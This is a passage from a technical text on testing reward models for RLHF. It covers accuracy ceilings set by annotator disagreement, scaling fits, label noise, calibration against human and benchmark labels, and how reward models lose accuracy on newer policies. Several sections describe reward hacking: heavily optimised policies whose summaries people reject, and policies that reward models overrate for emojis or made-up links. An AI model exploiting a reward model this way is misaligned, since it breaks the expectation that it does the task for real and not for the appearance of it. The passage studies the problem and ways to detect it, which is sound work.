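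InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. As with log loss, this agreement rate gives only a range for the best possible result, so an accuracy of 72 per cent may be close to the maximum or well below it. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach is 84 per cent if the annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, and 73 per cent if they split evenly on just over half the pairs and were unanimous on the rest.

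Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers, who labelled about 320 of the held-out pairs, agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of them. The reward model's predictions best matched the choices of the crowdworkers, which it had been trained to predict. More surprisingly, the largest model's predictions matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did.

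A model can do this without having better judgement than a person. Suppose that every pair divides people 75 to 25, and that researchers and crowdworkers come from the same population. Two people then agree 62.5 per cent of the time, very close to the observed figure, but a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with each of them 75 per cent of the time, because it lacks the individual variation that makes two people differ. The sample is also small, with a standard error of about 2.7 points if the pairs are independent. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was unrepresentative, because the model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

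### What larger models and more data add

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on seven language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. For the helpfulness comparisons, where crowdworkers picked the more helpful response, they fitted held-out accuracy with

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\times 10^{4}}$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons. Read with natural logarithms, the formula adds about 1.0 point for each doubling of the data and 0.5 for each doubling of the model. The whole range of model sizes, a factor of 4,000, is worth less than six points.

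The fit applies to one kind of data, and trends were less regular when Bai and colleagues mixed in the harmlessness comparisons, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful response. On a separate dataset of summaries, accuracy changed fairly sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may have to do with the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. The formula also cannot hold indefinitely, because it has no upper limit and disagreement between annotators limits the accuracy a model can reach.

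Later results confirm that the gain from extra data depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. The safety dataset, SafeRLHF, gave the largest average gains, between 2.4 and 4.7 per cent for each doubling of the data. On all four datasets, larger models gained less from a doubling than smaller ones. The two earlier projects they cite also differ widely. In a summarisation project, doubling the data added 1.1 per cent until the dataset reached 65,000 examples, while accuracy in Meta's Llama 2 project was still improving at 2.9 million.

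Shen and colleagues found that adding more training data from the same source often did not improve results on RewardBench, and sometimes made them worse. RewardBench contains pairs of responses for chat, safety and reasoning, with the better response marked in each pair. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data. Improvement on held-out pairs from one dataset is therefore poor evidence that the reward model is getting better in general.

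Two studies from 2026 extend the range of model sizes, though on benchmarks. *RewardUQ* covers models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and finds that accuracy generally improves or levels off with size. The accuracy of the models in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* depends on the benchmark:

| Parameters | RewardBench | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 87.8% | 61.1% |
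| 14 billion | 89.3% | 63.0% |
| 32 billion | 91.3% | 63.9% |
| 72 billion | 89.3% | 65.1% |

On PPE-Preference, which uses human votes, accuracy rises at every step. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter model does best, and the researchers attribute its lead over the largest model to its unusually strong base language model.

These trends are all in accuracy, so they don't show how scale affects the predicted probabilities. To measure that effect, developers should plot held-out log loss at each model size, before and after fitting a temperature.

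### Calibration curves from Anthropic's assistant

Calibration needs a larger test set than accuracy because the tester has to estimate a frequency in every bin. Bai and colleagues normally trained on 95 per cent of the pooled data and tested on 5 per cent, but for calibration they used a 65/35 split. The pooled data contained about 140,000 comparisons, so the test set grew from roughly 7,000 to 49,000. With ten equally full bins and independent comparisons, the standard error in a bin where the true frequency is 75 per cent falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.6. The reward model trains on less data, but according to the fitted formula this lowers its accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

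They plotted accuracy against the size of the score gap and compared the result with the logistic curve. A calibrated model should be right 73 per cent of the time at a gap of 1 and 88 per cent at a gap of 2. The model trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. The model for the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning it was right somewhat more often than its score gaps implied.

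This is good calibration for scores with no fitted temperature. Training for a single pass over the data probably helped, since repeated passes tend to widen the score gaps on training pairs beyond what is accurate for new pairs. Because the labels are people's actual choices, this is the most direct evidence here that a reward model's probabilities can match human choices.

The result comes from filtered data, however. Crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference. The held-out pairs are therefore easier than the pairs a policy produces, and a model calibrated on them will be overconfident on unfiltered pairs. Suppose the model gives its favoured response an 80 per cent chance of being preferred in each of a group of pairs, and this is accurate for the pairs that survive the filter. If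 one pair in five would have been dropped, and people choose between the responses in those pairs at random, people prefer the model's favoured response in only 74 per cent of the whole group.

An average over helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can also hide a failure on one of them. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in training by ten, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4 per cent for the smallest model but by only 1.5 per cent for the largest. A tester with mixed data should therefore report accuracy and calibration for each kind of comparison as well as overall.

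### Pairs in which both responses score highly

As a policy trains, it produces more responses that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's accuracy on pairs of such responses matters more. Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both scores exceeded a threshold and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

They name three possible causes: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two responses that both score highly will have similar scores. The last of these would lower accuracy even for a reward model whose probabilities are all correct. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Such a model is right about 73 per cent of the time over all pairs. If we keep only pairs in which both scores are more than one standard deviation above the mean, the typical gap between scores is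 less than half as wide and accuracy falls to about 61 per cent.

Accuracy can fall among high-scoring pairs even if the reward model works perfectly, because the responses are close in quality, or it can fall because the model no longer ranks such responses reliably. Calibration on these pairs can distinguish the two explanations. If the model's probabilities imply 61 per cent accuracy and people agree with it 61 per cent of the time, the pairs are merely close. If people agree only 52 per cent of the time, the differences between its highest scores are mostly error. Some such error is likely, because selecting responses with scores above a threshold favours those the model overrates.

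In both cases, small differences near the top of the scale give a policy little reliable guidance. Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further training once a policy reached high scores.

### Training on wrong labels

Shen and colleagues tested how label noise affects reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. They describe performance as largely unaffected until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. With 30 per cent flipped, models trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses and rankings were both produced by language models, kept 93 to 95 per cent of their best accuracy. Models trained on HH-RLHF kept 79 to 93 per cent.

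These percentages make the noisy models look better than they are, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. If the best accuracy was 70 per cent, for example, a model that kept 95 per cent of it would score 66.5 per cent, a modest loss. A model that kept 79 per cent would score about 55 per cent, losing about three quarters of the best model's advantage over guessing.

Some robustness is nonetheless what the mathematics predicts. If a share *f* of the labels is flipped at random, a pair that divides annotators in the proportion *q* appears in the data with the proportion

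$$q'=f+(1-2f)\,q$$

When a fraction *f* = 0.3 of the labels are flipped, a response that was preferred 95 per cent of the time is preferred 68 per cent of the time, and a 75 per cent preference falls to 60 per cent. The majority preference on each pair stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so with unlimited data the ranking would not change. With limited data the ranking gets worse because each label is less informative. On evenly matched pairs, a label from the noisy set carries about (1 − 2*f*)², or 16 per cent, of the information in a clean one.

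Flipping labels moves the predicted probabilities towards 0.5. For UltraFeedback, flipping 30 per cent of the labels lowered the ECE from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model was overconfident. The same noise would have made a well-calibrated model under-confident, with predictions of 60 per cent for pairs that really split 75 to 25, and its ECE would have risen. A fitted temperature could correct the overconfidence without lowering accuracy.

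Shen and colleagues also found that the probabilities of models trained on HH-RLHF moved towards 0.5 faster than those of models trained on most other datasets, and suggest that its labels may have been noisier to begin with. That would fit the 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. However, in data with one label per pair, differences of opinion would look the same as labelling errors.

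### Calibration against benchmark labels

Most of the newer calibration results for reward models come from benchmarks, where the label is a fixed answer rather than one person's choice. The results also differ in what the model has to predict.

| Study | Source of the labels | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers' choices | Which of two responses a person picks |
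| *RewardUQ* | RewardBench | Which of two responses the benchmark marks as better |
| Thies and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Which of four responses the benchmark marks as best |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Quality labels checked by GPT-4o and people | Whether a response is bad, normal or good |

The source of the labels can change whether a reward model appears calibrated. Suppose that, for a set of pairs, people prefer response A three times in four and a reward model gives A a probability of 0.75. The model is perfectly calibrated to people's preferences. If a benchmark labels A as better in every pair, the same model has an ECE of 0.25 and appears badly under-confident. A model that is rightly certain of the benchmark's answer would be overconfident about people's preferences. Both results are correct, but a developer who wants to predict how users will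 choose should not rely on the benchmark figure.

*RewardUQ*, which has the broadest design, compares four ways of attaching an uncertainty range to each score. Two train several small components side by side and measure how much their scores differ. The third measures how much the scores differ when random parts of the network are switched off, and the fourth mathematically estimates the uncertainty of a single final layer. The researchers started from general Qwen3 language models and from Skywork reward models that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained both kinds on three datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 pairs.

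They chose the settings on about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback, considering only settings with an ECE below 0.05. On RewardBench the ECE typically stayed below 0.10. They computed it separately for each of the benchmark's four categories and then averaged the results, so overconfidence in one category could not cancel underconfidence in another. No method was best throughout, and the starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that left the language model frozen benefited most from starting with a reward model.

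An ECE below 0.10 is respectable, but it doesn't mean the models are equally good. The smaller models' probabilities clustered around 0.5, which makes their ECE look better than it should, and they were slightly overconfident when they did make confident predictions. The larger models made more confident predictions and were usually right, but their confident errors did not become rarer as quickly as their confident correct answers became more common. *RewardUQ* also tests the uncertainty ranges by measuring how far the observed frequencies fall outside them. This error was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for one method at 32 billion parameters.

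Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2. It was strongest for safety and for Focus, a category that tests whether a model notices answers that miss the question. It was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in those two categories because a small slip makes an answer completely wrong.

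Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. If two reward models are both 95 per cent confident on average, and one is right 70 per cent of the time and the other 80, their calibration errors are at least 0.25 and 0.15. The more accurate model looks better calibrated even if its confidence is no better a guide to which of its predictions are wrong. Developers may also have scaled the raw scores for reinforcement learning without considering the probabilities they imply. Fitting a temperature to each model before ranking them would largely remove both effects.

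*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports the largest improvement in ECE. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. In a second version, the researchers also label some training responses as bad, normal or good and train the model to put most of its probability on ratings 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 accordingly. They group the ratings into the same three tiers to measure calibration.

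| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Trained on preference pairs | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Trained with quality labels as well | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The fall from 26.72 to 5.18 per cent is relative to Qwen2.5, the general language model from which the researchers started, not to a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same pairs. The table therefore cannot show whether predicting ratings gives better calibration than predicting a single score. The researchers did compare the two methods for accuracy, which was 1.1 to 2.1 points lower with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

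The best model also had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the same three tiers that the test uses. On RewardBench's ordinary pairs, it was slightly less accurate than the version without quality labels, at 88.9 per cent against 91.3. Much of the improvement in ECE again comes from higher accuracy. If all three models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was 96, 92 and 96 per cent, so it hardly changed from the first model to the last, while accuracy rose by 21 points and ECE fell by about as much.

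### Responses that the test set does not contain

A held-out set can reveal errors only on the kinds of response it contains. Suppose that one pair in a thousand includes a page like the one in the bread example, and that the reward model gets every such pair wrong. These errors lower its accuracy on the whole set by only 0.1 percentage points, and a test set of 1,000 pairs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such page. Once a policy has learned to write these pages nine times in ten, the same error affects most of the responses the reward model scores.

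Bai and colleagues trust the scores as probabilities only for responses like those in the training data, and only within the range of scores that the calibration curves cover. A policy can leave that range in small steps that each look safe. If a reward model scores a new policy's responses 2 points above an older policy's, and the older policy's 2 points above the original assistant's, the Bradley–Terry model implies a gap of 4 between the new policy and the original assistant. Bai and colleagues point out that both gaps of 2 could be well calibrated while the gap of 4 is not. They would expect the true gap to be smaller than 4.

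Their data also contains a clear case of reward models failing just outside the comparisons they learned from. Models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Testing on held-out helpfulness pairs would not have revealed this, however carefully the tester split them, because the preferences that made the model accurate on those pairs were the wrong ones for harmful requests.

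Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which included answers written by people. The best accuracy was 86 per cent. In three cases the largest model was confidently wrong, each time favouring a thorough, well-written answer with misleading content over an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. The model strongly preferred a long explanation of the Electoral College, with the wrong number of electors, over an apology for not knowing and a suggestion to search the web. Bai and colleagues suggest that the error may have occurred because Anthropic's researchers wrote the explanation, while the training comparisons contained only text from language models.

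## Human judgements of newer policies

The most direct way to find errors that an old test set misses is to ask people to judge the new responses. A tester saves snapshots of the policy at several points in training and samples responses to the same prompts from each one. Annotators compare pairs of responses without knowing which snapshot produced them. The tester then scores the same pairs with a reward model whose weights stayed fixed throughout, and computes accuracy, log loss and calibration separately for each snapshot.

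Bai and colleagues call this a rigorous way to study the problem, but say that collecting the labels can be slow and expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70 to 65 per cent, at the 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about 1,400 independent pairs from each snapshot. Much of the evidence below comes from projects at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 2020 and 2023. Their policies were far weaker than current ones, so the figures are out of date, but the methods still apply.

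### Pairs from one snapshot and pairs from two

Suppose the newest policy answers every question with a page of headings, and the reward model adds 1.5 points to any such page. If both responses in a pair come from this policy, the extra points cancel in the score gap, so the reward model may still rank the two correctly. If one response comes from an older policy that wrote short answers, the 1.5 points stay in the gap. Even when people find the two answers equally good, the reward model gives the newer one an 82 per cent chance of being preferred.

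Pairs from the newest snapshot alone show whether the reward model can guide the next step of training, because reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both compare one policy's responses to the same prompt. Pairs that compare a new snapshot with an old one show whether the rise in score during training reflects real improvement. Good results on one kind of pair don't guarantee good results on the other. In the example, the rankings are fine but the developer greatly overestimates progress. A reward model could also estimate the average improvement correctly while ranking the newest responses little better than chance, and then further training would mostly reinforce noise.

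It also helps to have annotators compare the same two old policies in every batch, since annotators' standards can shift as they gain experience or as new people join. Similarly, in an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues (2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*) included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Annotators preferred the model's summaries at a roughly constant rate, which makes it less likely that later changes in the results came from the annotators.

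When the policy also acts as the judge, as in DeepSeek-V4, developers also need to save a copy of the judge. Otherwise the judge and the responses change together, and the tester cannot tell which caused a change in accuracy.

### Scores that overstated progress

Anthropic ran a snapshot test on its final policy. Crowdworkers chatted with two snapshots at once and picked the better response at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted the wins into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. If one snapshot's rating is higher by $\Delta E$, its expected win rate is

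$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta E/400}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta E}{174}\right)$$

because 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10 is about 174. This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A score gap of 1, which implies a win rate of 73 per cent, corresponds to 174 Elo points.

If the reward model's scores were accurate, a snapshot that scored 1 point above the starting policy on average should have gained about 174 Elo points in crowdworkers' judgements. The snapshots' Elo scores did rise substantially, but by considerably less than the reward model's scores predicted.

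To find out why, Bai and colleagues calculated the Elo ratings in four ways:

| Estimate | Conversations | What determines the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Score during training | Held-out prompts | Average reward-model score |
| Score on the test conversations | Crowdworkers' chats with the snapshots | Average reward-model score |
| Reward model's choices | Crowdworkers' chats with the snapshots | Which response scores higher |
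| Crowdworkers' choices | Crowdworkers' chats with the snapshots | Which response the person picked |

Each estimate differs from the one above it in only one way. Using the crowdworkers' chats instead of the held-out prompts removed a significant part of the discrepancy. Replacing average scores with the reward model's choices made little difference. The remaining discrepancy was disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same responses.

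The conversations differed because, during training, the policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' chats, the two snapshots had also written all the earlier responses, and each chat continued from the response the person picked. This may have narrowed the gap, since a weaker snapshot was often continuing a conversation that a stronger one had shaped, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Either way, anyone who compares a training curve with human ratings should rescore the conversations that people rated, because otherwise a change of prompts can look like a failure of the reward model.

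Converting an average score into a win rate can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a new snapshot scores 4 points above the old one on half the prompts and 2 points below it on the rest. The average gap is 1, which implies a win rate of 73 per cent. If the reward model is perfectly calibrated, the new snapshot wins 98 per cent of the time on the first half and 12 per cent on the second, an average of only 55 per cent. Counting how often the reward model scores the new snapshot higher can exaggerate progress too. If every gap is 0.5, this method gives a win rate of 100 per cent, although the new snapshot should win only 62 per cent of the time. Averaging the predicted probabilities over pairs avoids both errors. None of the four estimates uses this method, so part of the remaining discrepancy may come from the conversion.

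Bai and colleagues also dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker was unsure. They did the same when training the reward model, so it is fair to compare the predicted ratings with the actual ones. But counting the dropped comparisons as ties would have brought the snapshots' ratings closer together.

### How people judged heavily optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when training goes much further. They trained a range of policies with different KL penalties against an early version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by people. Because the human summaries stayed the same, the policies' win rates are directly comparable.

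People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With further optimisation, their preferences fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them. Stiennon and colleagues published examples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, and describe these summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though still true to the rough gist of the posts.

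That policy is an extreme case. The project's two final policies had divergences of 14 and 18 nats, and best-of-n sampling with 512 draws reached only 5.2. The experiment shows that a reward model can end up worse than useless on a policy trained against it, but not that this happens with the amount of optimisation developers normally use.

Distance from the starting policy was not a reliable guide to quality either. Stiennon and colleagues mention, without giving the data, that people judged summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be similar in quality at the same average score, even though the reinforcement learning policies had a larger KL divergence. A divergence that was safe for one method therefore cannot be used as a limit for the other.

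### Two explanations for falling accuracy

Reward models tend to be less accurate on pairs from newer policies, even at ordinary amounts of training. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74 per cent of held-out pairs from its initial assistant, 70 per cent from best-of-n sampling and 67 per cent from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Its training data included comparisons from all three groups, so these results do not measure how accurate an older reward model would be on policies missing from its training data, though it would presumably do worse.

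The last drop, from 70 to 67 per cent, could be partly chance. If Anthropic held out 5 per cent of each group, as in its standard split of the first two, the newest group had about 1,100 test pairs, and that drop is less than two standard errors. The full drop from 74 to 67 per cent is more than four standard errors. The kind of comparison may also have changed, because nearly half the comparisons in the first group concerned harmlessness, and the last group contained only helpfulness comparisons.

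As with pairs of high-scoring responses, there are two possible explanations. Bai and colleagues think the newer responses are harder to tell apart, in which case the reward model doesn't need fixing. It may instead be making more mistakes on pairs where people largely agree, and would then need new training data.

Data from Meta indicates how much the closeness of the responses matters. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons, more than 1.4 million in total, and used its latest chat models to write the responses. Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred response was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, and tested each on its own kind of comparison:

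| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Helpfulness accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

As the chat model improved, the share of pairs in the lowest category rose sharply and the share in the highest fell. This shift can lower overall accuracy even if the reward model is no worse within any category. For example, suppose the four categories, from strongest preference to weakest, make up 30, 30, 25 and 15 per cent of an early batch, and 10, 20, 35 and 35 per cent of a later one. With the helpfulness accuracies in the table, overall accuracy falls from 68 to 62 per cent. Anthropic's decline was about the same size.

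Meta's accuracy curves rise from batch to batch, but that does not contradict this. Meta kept retraining the reward models on more data, and accuracy had not levelled off by the end. The curves therefore combine the benefit of extra data with any harm from the change of policy. The prompts also changed, because Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without data from the latest policy, but it cites earlier work for this rather than testing one fixed reward model on successive batches.

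### Asking several people about the same pair

Several labels per pair can help separate the two explanations, because they show how far people agree with one another. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries from the same policy, first for a supervised model and then for the final policy trained with reinforcement learning. Both policies had 6.7 billion parameters. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with an annotator, with standard errors in percentage points:

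| Scorer | Supervised policy | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |

This is close to a snapshot test with a fixed reward model. The final policy was trained against the larger reward model, so that model's training data could not have included the policy's summaries. The data did include more than 8,000 pairs from earlier, smaller policies trained with reinforcement learning, which probably made it more similar to the new summaries.

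The larger reward model's agreement with annotators fell by 7.4 points, about three standard errors, while agreement between annotators fell by 10.4 points. If these figures are taken at face value, the new summaries were harder to judge, and the reward model did not get worse relative to people. Agreement between annotators and ROUGE, an older measure based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary, fell to chance.

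The range of possible accuracies for a perfect reward model also falls. With 70.8 per cent agreement between annotators, a perfect model would agree with one of them between 71 and 82 per cent of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over pairs. With 60.4 per cent agreement, the range is 60 to 73 per cent. But the second agreement rate has a wide 95 per cent interval, from about 49 to 72 per cent. The data is consistent with the new pairs being closer, but does not rule out that people found both sets equally hard and the reward model got worse.

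The smaller reward model fell by 10 points even though the policy had not trained against it. Exploitation of errors specific to the larger model is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although two reward models fitted to the same comparisons probably share some errors.

Results from Meta also suggest that annotators agree less when the policies are closer in quality. Three annotators rated each pair of responses in Meta's human evaluation, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. It was towards the bottom of that range when the two policies had similar win rates, and towards the top when one was clearly better.

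A more sensitive test compares the reward model's accuracy on old and new pairs, using only pairs that annotators label unanimously. With five annotators, a pair on which people are evenly divided has only a 6 per cent chance of being labelled unanimously, against 25 per cent with three. If accuracy on the unanimous pairs is 95 per cent for old pairs and 80 per cent for new ones, the closeness of the responses is a poor explanation for the drop, because people had little trouble choosing. The tester can also use the repeated labels to estimate their entropy and subtract it from the log loss.

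Some disagreement comes from hasty judgement rather than different preferences. On the hardest summaries, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time when they did the labelling themselves, and about 95 per cent of the time in cases they discussed. An apparent limit on accuracy may therefore partly reflect how carefully people worked.

Repeated labels cannot reveal mistakes that all the labellers make. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A reward model that learned to favour made-up links would match those crowdworkers' labels, and a policy that produced more such links would appear to have improved. Finding these errors requires labels from people with the time and expertise to check the responses.

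### Comparing pairs with the same score gap

The tester can also group old and new pairs by score gap and check how often people choose the higher-scoring response. This needs only one label per pair. In the following example, the reward model is perfectly calibrated on the old pairs. On the new pairs its accuracy falls from 80 to 69 per cent, for one of two reasons:

| Score gap | Old pairs: share | Old pairs: accuracy | New pairs are closer: share | New pairs are closer: accuracy | Reward model is worse: share | Reward model is worse: accuracy |
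|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 62% | 70% | 62% | 30% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 82% | 25% | 82% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 30% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 30% | 79% |
| All pairs | | 80% | | 69% | | 69% |

When the responses are only closer in quality, large score gaps become rarer, but a gap of 3 still predicts that 95 per cent of people will choose the higher-scoring response. When the reward model is worse, the gaps are as large as before, but people agree with the model less often at each gap size.

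Matched gaps can also hide errors in the reward model. Suppose the new policy writes such polished answers that the reward model no longer detects factual errors in them and gives both responses in every pair nearly the same score. It predicts about 50 per cent and is right about 50 per cent of the time, so its calibration looks perfect. The small gaps suggest closely matched responses, yet nine people in ten may prefer the accurate one. This error is the grouping loss from the decomposition of log loss. Repeated labels reveal it, because people agree with one another far more than they agree with the reward model. A tester with the budget should use both methods on the same pairs.

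### Policies that a reward model overrates

Meta used its own reward models to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. It worried that a reward model may overrate a policy trained against it, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge. The results favoured Llama 2-Chat less strongly under GPT-4 than under Meta's reward models, but its latest version still had a win rate above 60 per cent. When people compared the largest Llama 2-Chat model with ChatGPT on helpfulness, it won 36 per cent of the comparisons and tied 31.5 per cent, which is a win rate of about 52 per cent if each tie counts as half a win.

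The human comparison used different prompts, so the judges may not account for all of the difference. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. When Meta removed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, from ChatGPT alone, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36 to 44 per cent.

Developers can look for the same problem across many policies without collecting new labels if they have public ratings. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, used Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which imply a win rate $P$ for any policy against any other. Zhu and colleagues compared this with the reward model's average predicted probability over $N$ prompts:

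$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i-s_i^{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \text{mismatch}=\frac{|\hat P-P|}{\max(P,\,1-P)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the policy's response to prompt $i$, and $s_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference policy's response. A mismatch of zero means the two win rates are equal.

For most policies, the scores from the five reward models tested rose with the Arena ratings. One clear exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small open model given extra training on preferences. Against GPT-4o-mini, its mismatch under the Skywork reward model was 0.639. A mismatch that large would occur, for example, if Arena voters chose the Gemma model 40 per cent of the time and the reward model predicted 78 per cent.

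The ordinary version of the same Gemma model had a mismatch of 0.155, so the extra preference training seems to have produced responses that the reward model overrates. Zhu and colleagues also scored all 228 models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which has 805 test prompts. Many small models with preference training ranked near the top, although far larger commercial models dominate Chatbot Arena. Zhu and colleagues chose the preference-trained Gemma model for their main experiments because it had the largest mismatch against GPT-4o-mini. On the same pair of policies, the other four reward models had mismatches ranging from 0.162 to 0.554.

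To correct the bias, they add a constant to all the overrated policy's scores, chosen so that the average predicted win rate matches the Arena win rate. If the predicted rate is 78 per cent, the Arena rate is 40 per cent and the score gap is the same for every pair, the constant is about −1.7. They then relabel pairs from the two policies on 20,000 prompts using the adjusted scores, and fine-tune the reward model on the new labels. Skywork's accuracy on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences between good and bad responses, rose from 68.7 to 73.9 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same pairs without the adjustment gave 68.9 per cent, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. The reward model with the smallest mismatch gained almost nothing on chat and became slightly less accurate overall.

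Using one constant for each policy is a coarse correction. Before the adjustment, emojis were 2.4 times as common in the responses Skywork ranked higher as in those it ranked lower. Afterwards they were 0.6 times as common, so the adjustment seems to have reversed the bias rather than removed it. The mismatch also varied with the task, from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Fitting a separate constant for each type of task raised the average RM-Bench score by another 0.9 points.

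The method finds only errors that a policy's responses have in common, so a low mismatch is no evidence that the reward model can rank the newest policy's responses correctly. The Arena ratings also come from different prompts, and from voters who may themselves like emojis and bold text. A reward model whose scores are too spread out overall will show some mismatch even if it favours no particular policy. Fitting a temperature beforehand would reduce that part of the mismatch.

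### Retraining on fresh comparisons

As their policies changed, Anthropic and Meta both collected comparisons of the latest responses and retrained the reward model, roughly once a week. Anthropic did this for about five weeks. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the new policies also benefited from about 20 per cent more comparisons and better training settings.

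Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the initial assistant, and another on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 each from the initial assistant, best-of-n sampling and policies trained with reinforcement learning. They then used each reward model to train a policy with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model, so neither dataset size nor the settings can explain the advantage.

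The result supports retraining, but it doesn't fully isolate the reward model's effect, because each policy also trained on different prompts, taken from its own set of comparisons. The later labels may also have been better, since the crowdworkers probably improved over time. The experiment measured which policies people preferred, not how accurate or well calibrated each reward model was on new responses.

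Comparisons collected after repeated retraining may also cover fewer kinds of answer, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied. Anthropic partly countered this by using several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds of retraining. For the next round of annotation, Meta sampled from both its new model and the previous one. This added variety and let it compare the two models on new prompts at no extra cost.

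The same labels can provide a regular snapshot test of the old reward model, with no additional annotation, if the tester scores each new batch before adding it to the training data. Meta set aside 1,000 pairs from each batch for testing. At that sample size, a change in accuracy between two batches has a standard error of about 2 points, so a developer who relied on those pairs alone could easily miss a decline of 2 points a week for several weeks. Scoring the whole incoming batch, which at Meta grew to nearly 250,000 comparisons, would reveal the decline almost at once.

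## Experiments with altered responses or a simulated human judge

Human labels for each new policy are expensive, and they show only what a few annotators chose. Experimenters can avoid the cost by accepting an artificial setting. Some alter responses that people have already compared and keep the old labels. Others replace the annotators with a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth. They can then measure a smaller reward model's errors exactly, on as many responses as they like.

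### Translated and scrambled summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small open reward model on human comparisons of summaries similar to those in its training data. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German, and assumed that people's original preferences still applied.

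| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
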